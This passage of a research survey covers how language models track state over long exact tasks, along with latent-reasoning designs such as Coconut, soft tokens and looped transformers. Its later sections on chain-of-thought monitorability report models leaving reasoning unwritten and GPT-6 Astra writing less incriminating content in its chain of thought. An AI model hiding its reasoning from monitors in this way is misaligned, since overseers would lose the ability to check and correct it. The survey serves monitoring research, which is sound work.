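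It is unclear how common such compensation is outside simple sums. In a three-digit addition, a model can recover the right answer in several ways, including redoing the sum from the question. A long calculation leaves fewer alternatives to the written record, but Kang and colleagues suspect the problem would persist, because each step of a hard task may be easy enough to redo.

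## Experiments on long sequences of exact steps

A model relies heavily on its written record when it works through a long series of exact updates. Suppose it tracks the order of sixteen books through fifty swaps. After the thirtieth swap, it must either get the current order from something it wrote or work through all thirty swaps again. Only one order is correct, and one misplaced book can make the later orders wrong too. Experimenters can calculate the correct order after every swap, so they can find the first error in the written record.

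This makes state tracking a good test of loss to the model. But a failed run doesn't prove such a loss, since the model may have chosen a bad move despite having a good record.

Early tests used short sequences. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described three people in a line, had pairs swap places up to ten times, and asked whether one person was now to the left or right of another. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B was right 52% of the time when it answered directly, about chance, and 84% of the time when it wrote out its steps. GPT-4o was almost always right either way, so finding its limit takes a longer test.

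### How small errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step, 50 steps succeed about 60% of the time, because $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of $s$:

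$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of one half, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A test of single steps would record an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the model could complete tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, which makes runs last longer. If errors become more frequent as the text grows, runs are shorter than the formula predicts.

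### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the error rate does rise, and that models should therefore hand long exact tasks to a program. In their main task, a model receives a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and a target order. It must reach the target by swapping only neighbouring items, writing out the new list after each swap. For example, turning 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 takes three swaps: 3 with 1, then 4 with 2, then 3 with 2. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and depths ranged from 1 to 60. A program checks each solution by applying the model's swaps to the original list, and solutions may use more swaps than necessary.

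Guo and colleagues tested twelve models on 5,000 puzzles, with five conditions:

- The model reasons in text without help.
- The prompt also states how many swaps the shortest solution takes.
- The model can call an exact solver, which returns a shortest solution.
- The prompt encourages longer and more careful reasoning.
- The model reasons without help after further training on 5,000 shortest solutions. Only Llama 3.1 8B received this training.

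The table shows accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 for seven of the models. The horizon is the depth at which a model's unaided accuracy falls to 50%.

| Model | Unaided | Told the shortest length | Encouraged to reason longer | With the solver | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2% | 20.8% | 17.8% | 76.1% | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 22.1% | 19.0% | 78.3% | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6% | 29.8% | 25.3% | 85.2% | 28 |
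| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 34.2% | 29.1% | 89.7% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 93.6% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 45.9% | 40.4% | 93.1% | 29 |
| o3-mini | 42.1% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 94.2% | 31 |

The twelve models scored 17–42% when reasoning unaided and 76–94% with the solver. Stating the right length added 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points, and encouraging longer reasoning added about 1 point. The extra training raised Llama's score by 0.9 points. Even with the solver, models failed some puzzles because they called it incorrectly or miscopied its answer.

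To explain the decline, Guo and colleagues model the chance of an error at step $d$ as

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the initial error rate, $\gamma$ sets how fast it grows, and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which attention can still pick out earlier states clearly. Adding up the errors gives an upper limit on the chance that $d$ steps in a row are all correct:

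$$P(\text{no error in } d \text{ steps}) \le \exp\left(-\epsilon_0 d - \frac{\gamma d^2}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

For GPT-4o they use $\epsilon_0 = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.15$ and $L_{\text{eff}} = 150$. The error rate then starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 points per step. Setting the limit to one half gives $0.02d + 0.0005d^2 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and therefore

$$d^* = \frac{-0.02 + \sqrt{0.0004 + 0.001386}}{0.001} \approx 22.3$$

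If the error rate stayed at 2%, the horizon would be nearly 35 steps, but it is shorter because the rate grows. With the same parameters, including this growth, the horizon for a 95% chance of success is only 2.4 steps.

### Does the gap come from the way attention works?

Guo and colleagues fitted the parameters to GPT-4o's own accuracy curve, so the agreement between 22.3 and the model's measured horizon of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks. The data determine only the ratio $\gamma/L_{\text{eff}}$, so $\gamma = 0.30$ and $L_{\text{eff}} = 300$ would fit as well as 0.15 and 150. A rising error rate still fits the curve much better than a constant one. Adding a quadratic term to the error rate improves the fit further, but Guo and colleagues keep the simpler formula because its parameters are easier to interpret.

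They attribute the rise to attention spreading over more positions as the text grows, not to a lack of capacity. They estimate that one layer of a large model can read about 18,425 bits, whereas the order of sixteen items takes 44.3. They measured the spread of attention as entropy, which increased with each step in the open models. But this increase explains only about 11% of the growth in the error rate. They attribute the rest to weaker attention to the positions that matter, which they didn't measure separately.

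Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Llama 3.3 70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o but a lower score on puzzles deeper than 20. If it still solved half the puzzles at depth 28, it would have to fail nearly all the puzzles beyond depth 30 to average 24.6%. Such a sudden drop would not fit the formula, which describes a smooth decline.

The training result is their main evidence for an architectural ceiling. They reason that if models only tended to use the wrong amount of reasoning, practice on ideal solutions should help by at least 5 points. Stating the right length helped by 5.7 points on average, which supports the rival explanation by the same standard. The training raised accuracy from 86.5% to 92.7% on puzzles up to depth 10, and from 27.7% to 29.3% at depths 21 to 30, which are relative gains of 7% and 6%. A lower error rate per step should have produced a larger relative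 gain on longer puzzles, because the benefit would compound. So the training seems to have removed mistakes that occur about once per puzzle and left the error rate per step mostly unchanged. That could be due to the architecture or to a small training run on one 8B model. The small transformers that Li, Liu and colleagues trained learned to track shuffles when they could use their earlier written results as input.

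In the solver comparison, the solver chooses every swap and tracks every list, so the model only copies out the result. The gap of more than 50 points therefore shows how much an exact program helps with the whole task, but not how much of that help comes from storing state. A better test of lost state would let the model choose the swaps while a program maintained the list, but none of the five conditions does this.

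Two facts suggest that tracking still matters. First, these puzzles require very little search. Swapping any two neighbours in the wrong order relative to the target always brings the list one step closer to it, so a model that knows this rule only has to apply it to the current list. Second, Guo and colleagues found similar limits on tasks without any search. GPT-4o's horizon was 21 steps when it simulated a simple machine with a fixed set of states, and 19 when it followed variables through a Python program.

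Some language models could already execute far more than 19 to 31 steps in 2025, and none of the twelve models is among the strongest any more. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, followed by a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. The longest list that a model could add correctly at least 80% of the time was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps. However, a model can add numbers in any order and in separate groups, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, whereas it has to carry out shuffles in sequence.

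### Constant, rising or uneven error rates

By contrast, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* that a constant error rate per step fits all three of their tasks. They ran 6,000 trials with five models and between 5 and 50 steps. In one task, models rotated and shifted a 3×3 grid of numbers. In another, models updated seven variables that always had to hold different digits. In the third, models tracked alliances and rivalries among ten parties, where each new relationship could imply others.

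For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the variables, it does. A success rate of 98.7% per step predicts 94% accuracy after 5 steps and 52% after 50, and the model scored 98% and 55%. The fit is much worse on the grid:

| Steps on the grid | Predicted at 92.9% per step | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 58% |
| 10 | 48% | 25% |
| 25 | 16% | 20% |
| 50 | 3% | 10% |

The scores fall faster than predicted at first and then level off, so neither a constant nor a steadily rising error rate describes them. With 40 trials at each length, each score is a rough estimate, but chance is unlikely to explain a 23-point shortfall. Lucky answers may account for part of the levelling off. Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct answers followed written steps that contained an error. In these cases the written steps don't lead to the answer, so they don't show the reader how the model reached it.

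The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty. On the alliances task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35% after five updates and 5% after ten, because one wrong relationship spreads to every party connected with it. *LEAD* (2026) similarly reports that errors cluster on a few hard steps. If so, an average error rate is misleading. A model with 99% accuracy might make one mistake in every hundred ordinary steps, or it might get almost every step right but nearly always fail on one kind. In the second case, more practice at ordinary steps would not help.

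### Four causes of failure

A long run can fail because the model never wrote the state down, wrote it down wrongly, wrote it correctly but could not retrieve it, or stopped searching for a solution. If the model worked out a state but never wrote it down, or wrote it down and cannot find it again, it has lost information. A model that gives up may not have lost any. A wrongly written state may only reflect a calculation error, which a reader with the right answers can locate exactly.

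#### State the model never writes

When Sinha and colleagues told models to answer without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six dictionary entries. DeepSeek-R1, a version of that model trained to reason in text, managed over 100. It did better because it wrote down the intermediate totals, which are easy to express in text.

In other tasks, models fail even though they already write out the state. Guo and colleagues asked models for the full list after every swap, so few of the failures can have come from omitting it. Chapra and colleagues found that requiring models to write out the state in more detail did not extend their limit.

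Omissions are sometimes hard to recognise because one can work out the missing state from other text. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Models usually write a long list of moves but leave out the resulting positions. The list still determines the positions, because each disk is on the peg it last moved to. To find the positions of ten disks, a model has to look up ten moves, which may be hundreds of lines apart. A list of book swaps is harder to use, because finding one book's place can mean tracing it back through every swap.

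#### State the model writes wrongly

Guo and colleagues classified 2,847 failed runs across all their tasks. In 35% the model put an item in the wrong position, and in 27% it chose an operation but carried it out incorrectly. Another 6% contained impossible states. So about two thirds of the failures involved a wrongly written state. In the rest, the model announced success too early (21%) or got stuck in a loop (11%).

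Bad records and bad decisions are not always easy to separate, as an example from Guo and colleagues shows. A model had correctly reached 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 on the way to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It then chose to swap the 3 and the 4, which should have given 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but it wrote 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. Guo and colleagues count this as a tracking error. But the 3 and the 4 were already in the right order, so the chosen swap also led away from the target.

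Once a mistake is in the text, more mistakes tend to follow. In Guo and colleagues' runs, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. This alone doesn't prove that mistakes cause further mistakes, because a puzzle's difficulty may cause several of them.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier errors cause later ones. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without reasoning in text. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, they checked whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that they didn't count an inherited mistake again. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion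 parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors.

By contrast, Qwen3 models with thinking turned on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even if every previous answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns may have reduced the influence of those turns. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't reason, so in this task a shorter record could be better than a complete one.

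A newer experiment confirms part of this. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that changing how much of a model's answer so far is correct changes the accuracy of what comes next. The share of errors in the whole answer had about twice as much effect as the share in the last ten items. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, even when the share of errors stayed the same.

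The clearest demonstration of a persistent wrong state uses a counter. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a series of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's earlier answers stayed in its input, so it could get each count by adding one to the previous count.

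In 8,000 steps without interference, the model's count was never wrong. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and never corrected it. It could still add one at each step, but it failed because it accepted the written count as correct. Starting each new message with the true count was enough to return all 20 runs to the right number within two steps.

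In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the model usually corrected an altered sum, which it could recalculate from the question. Here, the model would have had to count all the previous records to correct an error.

#### State the model writes but does not retrieve

Serval's duplicates test retrieval more directly, because every earlier code is still in the input. The chance per step of a first error in recognising duplicates rose about sixfold, from 0.19% in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Over the same period, the counter stayed perfect and the model's ability to add the two numbers did not clearly change, a difference that an overall success rate would not have shown.

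The model was no worse at recognising codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps late in the run, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The second half also included longer gaps, and the model missed 20 of 80 codes repeated after 150 steps and 8 of 80 repeated after 300. Misses don't simply increase with distance, and Serval's design cannot separate the effect of distance from that of the number of codes accumulated. The model also reported new codes as duplicates more often in the second half, 39 times in 3,740 new codes compared with once in 3,860 in the first.

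A model that fails to retrieve its previous state can write down a wrong one. In another experiment, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. The counter then failed in all 20 runs and rarely recovered, although the previous correct count was still in the input and the model's additions were about as accurate as before. On one of the two computers Serval used, 5,072 of 8,000 answers had the wrong count.

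Adding useful text caused similar harm. When Serval listed all the codes that had already appeared, the model recognised duplicates somewhat better but lost count in all 20 runs. Adding information to the input can help with one part of a task and harm another. These results come from one small model that was not reasoning in text, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the method can be used to tell the causes apart.

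The total amount of text may matter less than what the model has to do with it. Guo and colleagues reduced the maximum input of Llama 3.3 70B from 128,000 to 16,000 tokens, and its horizon did not change. Since the written solutions were much shorter than either limit, this rules out the size of the input window as the cause, but not the distance between relevant lines. *LEAD* reports that handling each step in isolation improves the reliability of execution more than shortening the text does.

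#### Search the model abandons

A model may also stop before it has made a mistake. This possibility is central to the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In one of these puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, or 255 moves for 8 disks and 1,023 for 10.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that accuracy fell to almost zero in every puzzle beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made no difference. The researchers conclude that these models don't develop general problem-solving abilities. Sinha and colleagues conclude more narrowly from the same results that the models know the right plan but fail to execute it, because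 they follow it for many moves before going wrong.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the test instead. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the moves of a puzzle with at most 12 or 13 disks. Some models wrote that the pattern continued and that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. A grader that checks only the list of moves counts this as a failure to reason. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit and suggests that they misjudged how much they could write.

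The position of the first mistake is evidence against saving space as a full explanation. In their reply to critics, Shojaee and colleagues report that models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 with 8 disks, and within the first 100 moves with 10. A model that was only shortening its output would have stopped after a series of correct moves. One result also conflicts with a fixed error rate per step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. A longer solution has more steps that can go wrong, but that alone shouldn't make the first error come earlier.

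In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks, so neither output limits nor the difficulty of finding a position in a long text can be the whole cause. Occasional errors could be enough to explain the failures, since a model with 99.7% accuracy per move would complete the 255 moves needed for 8 disks less than half the time.

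When two copies of Gemini took turns, they did worse, struggling with as few as 4 disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves, so the record was usable, but their search went back and forth without reaching the goal.

The second puzzle in the dispute is River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that the original test included cases with no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases but noted that their models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where the solution takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could solve the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves but repeats the same pattern. It did worst with five pairs and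 a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work and the model has to search for one. The number of moves alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a puzzle is.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short Lua program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. In a small preliminary test, nearly all the programs were correct, and they took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test shows that the models could state a famous procedure that probably occurs in their training data, but not that they could carry it out themselves. Shojaee and colleagues excluded such programs because they wanted to test the model's own step-by-step execution. A user who only needs the moves can let a computer run the program, so the model never has to keep track of the disks.

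## Models that compute without writing their steps

If passing on only one token at a time limits a model's reasoning, a model that can pass on more should solve more problems, or solve the same problems in fewer steps. Several research groups have built such models, and their results help show how much the limit affects what a model can solve. To learn how much reasoning a reader could miss, researchers forbid an ordinary model to write any reasoning and test which problems it can still solve. The model could also leave the reasoning it does silently on those problems out of a written chain of thought.

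Both kinds of evidence need careful interpretation. A new design may perform poorly because nobody has found a good way to train it, even if it can pass more information between steps than written text can. Models also often write out steps they could do without writing.

### Coconut: feeding the last vector back in

Most of this work goes back to Coconut, the system that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An ordinary model turns the vector from its top layer into one token, and that token's own vector, called its embedding, enters the bottom layer in the next pass. Coconut leaves out everything between the two vectors:

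$$h^0_t = h^L_{t-1}$$

Here $h^L_{t-1}$ is the top layer's output vector at one position, and $h^0_t$ is the bottom layer's input vector at the next. After a set number of these "continuous thoughts", the model goes back to ordinary tokens to write its answer.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and uses six thoughts. The pass over the question produces the first thought, each thought produces the next, and the sixth produces the first word of the answer. That makes seven passes, so a calculation can run through 224 layers in a row before any word appears.

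Training is the difficult part. People have written many worked solutions that a model can imitate, but nobody knows what a good sequence of vectors looks like. Coconut therefore starts from written solutions and replaces their steps with thoughts in stages. Each thought depends on the one before, so the training procedure has to trace every error back through the whole chain of passes. This takes so much computation that Coconut stopped at six thoughts, according to Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*. They add that its benefits seem confined to a benchmark designed for the purpose. (The proof that one vector can hold several search paths at once also concerns a task chosen to suit it.)

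### Soft tokens

Butt and colleagues made a smaller change. Their model still computes a probability for every vocabulary entry, but during the reasoning the software doesn't pick one. The next pass receives a weighted average of all the embeddings, plus some random noise:

$$\tilde h^0_t = \sum_i p_i\, e_i + \sigma\varepsilon$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of entry $i$, $e_i$ is its embedding, and $\sigma\varepsilon$ is the noise. Say the model gives "3" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 40%. An ordinary model draws one of them and drops the other. A soft token passes both on, in proportion. In the experiments a temperature setting of 0.5 sharpened the mixture, which in this case would make it about 69% and 31%.

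A soft token passes on much more information than an ordinary one only when the model is undecided about what comes next, because the two are very similar when the model is nearly certain.

Other researchers had already tried such mixtures on models not trained with them, and disagreed about whether the mixtures helped. Butt and colleagues cite an analysis by Wu and colleagues (2025) suggesting that these models respond mainly to the most likely token in the mixture. If so, the mixture achieves little more than always choosing that token would.

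The noise is there to make reinforcement learning possible. In this kind of training, a model attempts the same problem many times, and the training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. Without noise, the same question would always produce the same sequence of mixtures, so there would be nothing to compare. With noise every attempt differs, and the software can calculate how likely each noisy vector was:

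$$\log \pi(\tilde h^0_t) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left\lVert \tilde h^0_t - h^0_t \right\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $h^0_t$ is the mixture before the noise. Training then shifts the mixtures towards the noisy versions that led to right answers. The extra cost is small, so Butt and colleagues could train on chains of hundreds of vectors, where Coconut had managed six.

One study trained three Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model made 32 attempts per problem, and its reward depended only on the final answer. The study compared training with ordinary tokens, soft tokens, and "fuzzy" tokens, which are practically ordinary tokens with noise added. It then tested every trained model with all three kinds of token.

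With one attempt per problem, the three kinds of training gave about the same accuracy. When only one of 32 attempts had to be right, the models trained with soft or fuzzy tokens did better on average. Varying the answers across attempts can raise this second score. A model with a 5% chance of solving a hard problem will solve it at least once in 32 independent attempts about 81% of the time, while a model that makes the same mistake every time will never solve it.

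The models did best when they trained with soft or fuzzy tokens and then reasoned in ordinary ones. If using a single token at each step had limited them, they should have done best when they could keep using mixtures. Adding soft tokens to a model that had trained with ordinary ones brought no benefit either. Fuzzy tokens carry hardly any information about the alternatives, so if they help too, the benefit probably comes from the noise during training. Ordinary training also made the models worse, on average, at predicting the text of three unrelated tests, while soft training did not.

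The experiment can't rule out a bottleneck in other models or on other tasks. All three models were first trained on ordinary text, so they handle ordinary tokens best, and a model trained on mixtures from the start might use them better. School mathematics also requires little information to pass from one step to the next, since a running total fits in one or two tokens. Tracking the order of sixteen books on a shelf, which takes at least three tokens to record, would be a harder test.

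### Does a model use what its thoughts contain?

A wider channel helps only if the model uses it to carry useful information. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested this with chess. The study first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,002 positions, each with the best move from the chess engine Stockfish and an explanation in five sections, such as king safety and captures. It then replaced the written sections with Coconut-style thoughts, one section at a time, before applying reinforcement learning that gave illegal moves the lowest possible score and scored legal moves by quality. A separate copy of the model went through reinforcement learning while still reasoning in words.

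| Training | Legal moves | False claims of checkmate in 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating written explanations | 38% | 28 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning in words | 52% | 0 |
| Thoughts in place of the explanations | 48% | 19 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 61% | 0 |

The model's moves became legal more often, but they didn't get any closer to Stockfish's choices.

Kshirsagar then replaced every thought with the same fixed vector and, separately, with random noise of matching size. Neither change made a difference. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy slightly, but the drop became clear only in a sample ten times as large. Only all-zero vectors caused a collapse, with the share of legal moves falling to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it.

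So the model needed something in those positions, but it didn't matter what. The collapse is weak evidence that the thoughts contribute to its play, because a vector of zeros is probably unlike anything in the network's training. Kshirsagar concludes that training with thoughts improved the weights, and that the model did not use its thoughts as a scratchpad while it played. That fits the results well. It also means that the 61% to 52% lead is little evidence of how vectors compare with words, particularly since the model with thoughts went through an extra stage of training.

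This result comes from one model, which still broke the rules in 39% of positions, on a task where finding a legal move may not take a long calculation. The two-layer network that Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch on street maps did seem to use its thoughts, which came to resemble the places it had reached. The difference may be that the network needed its thoughts to get the answer on those maps.

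Other attempts to improve silent reasoning through reinforcement learning have failed. Kshirsagar cites a study in which a Coconut-style model did no better after such training. The usual method raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts, but a silent chain has no tokens. Butt and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise.

These disappointing results don't show that one token per pass is enough, because a model gains nothing from the wider channel if it never learns during training to put useful results into its vectors.

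### Looped transformers

A looped transformer gets extra depth without adding anything to the sequence. It runs some of its layers several times at each position before it writes a token:

$$h^{(k+1)} = B\big(h^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $B$ is the block of repeated layers and $k$ counts the rounds. Suppose a model has 32 layers and runs the middle eight four times. A vector then passes through the first twelve layers once, the middle eight four times, and the last twelve once. That is 56 layers of computation, but the network stores weights for only 32. Butt and colleagues point out that designers could in principle repeat the block any number of times.

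In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) traces looped transformers from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to ByteDance's Ouro, Google's Mixture-of-Recursions and Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in 2026. Ouro is another model that reinforcement learning did not significantly improve. According to Kshirsagar, its developers attributed this partly to the model already being near its limit and partly to software that could not handle a varying number of loops.

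A loop partly solves the problem of results that form too high in the stack for lower layers to use. A partial result from the end of the block can return to the start of the block without first being written as a word. The text looks the same to a reader, but the model does more computation between one word and the next.

### Filler tokens

A row of dots after the question lets the model do more computation in parallel, but doesn't let it do more steps in sequence.

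A model could use dots to work out whether any three of ten numbers add up to zero. The ten numbers form 45 pairs. With 45 dots, the model could use each dot's position to take one pair and look for a third number that brings the sum to zero. A later layer would then only have to check whether any position had found one. Dots would not help the model follow 45 swaps of books on a shelf, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

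"Pause tokens", which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2024, are placeholders with a similar purpose. The table compares the ways of adding computation.

| Method | What the next step receives | Extra depth | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | One chosen token | One full pass per token | Words |
| Filler tokens | A dot, always the same | None | Dots |
| Soft tokens | A mixture of the whole vocabulary | One full pass per step | At best, a list of likely words |
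| Coconut | The vector from the top layer | One full pass per thought | Nothing |
| Looped transformer | The vector from the end of the block | One block per loop | The usual text, perhaps shorter |

### What models can solve without writing

No-CoT capability, meaning what a model can solve without writing any reasoning, can also be measured on ordinary models. It indicates how large each gap in a chain of thought can be. For example, a model that can do three steps of a calculation silently can write down only every third result and still reach the answer. No-CoT capability doesn't limit the total amount left out, because a long chain of thought can have many such gaps.

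These gaps vary in size between models. Nearly all of the eleven models Dhoot tested could decode nearly every coded hint when they could write out their reasoning, so almost all the differences came from how well they decoded hints without writing it out.

One type of hint was a small logic puzzle. For example, the clues might be that the right option is not A and that its position in the list is odd, which leaves only C among four options. Most of the models could solve these puzzles without writing out their reasoning, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b could not. A text that skips from the two clues to "C" would therefore omit a step that only some models need to write out.

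Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could answer the multiplication problems without writing steps, unlike most of the other models, but the problems are easier than they look. One asks for the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4. Since 100 is a multiple of 4, only the last two digits of each number matter. Dividing 81 by 4 leaves 1 and dividing 50 by 4 leaves 2, so the remainder is 1 × 2 = 2. The same shortcut reduces 42,098 × 4,657 to 2 × 1. Dhoot reports that longer numbers hardly changed the models' accuracy without written steps, as expected if they used the shortcut. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may therefore not have multiplied the full five-digit numbers, although they still solved problems that most of the other models could not.

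Another family of hints is more resistant to such tricks. The model starts with 3 and three times replaces $x$ with the remainder of $83x + 15$ after division by 97. This gives 70, then 5, then 42, and each result depends on the one before. Such tests are a better guide to how many dependent steps a model can take between written words.

Some models also gave no answer when they had to reply immediately, and Dhoot's main comparison leaves those cases out. Counting them as wrong makes OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b look even more dependent on writing their steps.

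#### The link with pretraining

No-CoT capability seems to rise as models get better at the task on which they first train, predicting text. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

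Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that lower perplexity in the base model (the model before further training) improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some architecture changes. They use this ability as one of two proxies for monitorability and call both imperfect, but they still expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

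draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence for the same correlation and asks all leading laboratories to publish their figures, as OpenAI has done. The post argues that architectural improvements can add to the effect of lower perplexity.

One plausible reason for the link is that ordinary text seldom includes intermediate steps. Someone who writes "36 + 59 = 95" leaves out the carrying, so a network can predict the 95 reliably only if it does the sum within a single forward pass. Better prediction would then require more silent computation. But lower perplexity usually comes with larger networks and more training data, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which of these gives a model its ability to compute silently.

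Developers have some control over how much of its reasoning a model writes out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor. The smaller model has to write out more of its steps, and the extra tokens take time and computation.

A strong ability to reason without a written chain of thought shows only which steps a model could leave out. Dhoot's models usually wrote out the decoding anyway. The ability is simply an advantage for the model, because it can do more with a result before it needs to write anything down.

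### GPT-6 Astra

The question became a public dispute when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

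Astra also has more control over what its reasoning text looks like. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports that thirteen models followed instructions about that text, such as using only lowercase letters, between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a rate of 60.9% for Astra on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

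The most relevant measurement of what the reader loses comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. It estimated the difficulty of the mathematics problems Astra can solve without written reasoning, expressed as a length of time. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate is about 30 minutes, compared with the 5 to 9 minutes that Astra's general ability would have suggested. The institute warned that the figure may be too high because Astra may have seen the test problems in training. It also had little time for testing, which limited the depth of its analysis. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

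If the estimate is roughly right, Astra can leave a good deal more of its reasoning unwritten than earlier models could. Three months later, the same institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so the problem extends beyond Astra.

#### The report about recurrent depth

Two days before the release, the technology publication *The Information* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for a looped transformer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention architecture in its section on data and training. Most of what outsiders know about the architecture comes from *The Information*'s report and OpenAI employees' social media posts.

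The first reactions were severe. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if the report was accurate, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in activations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

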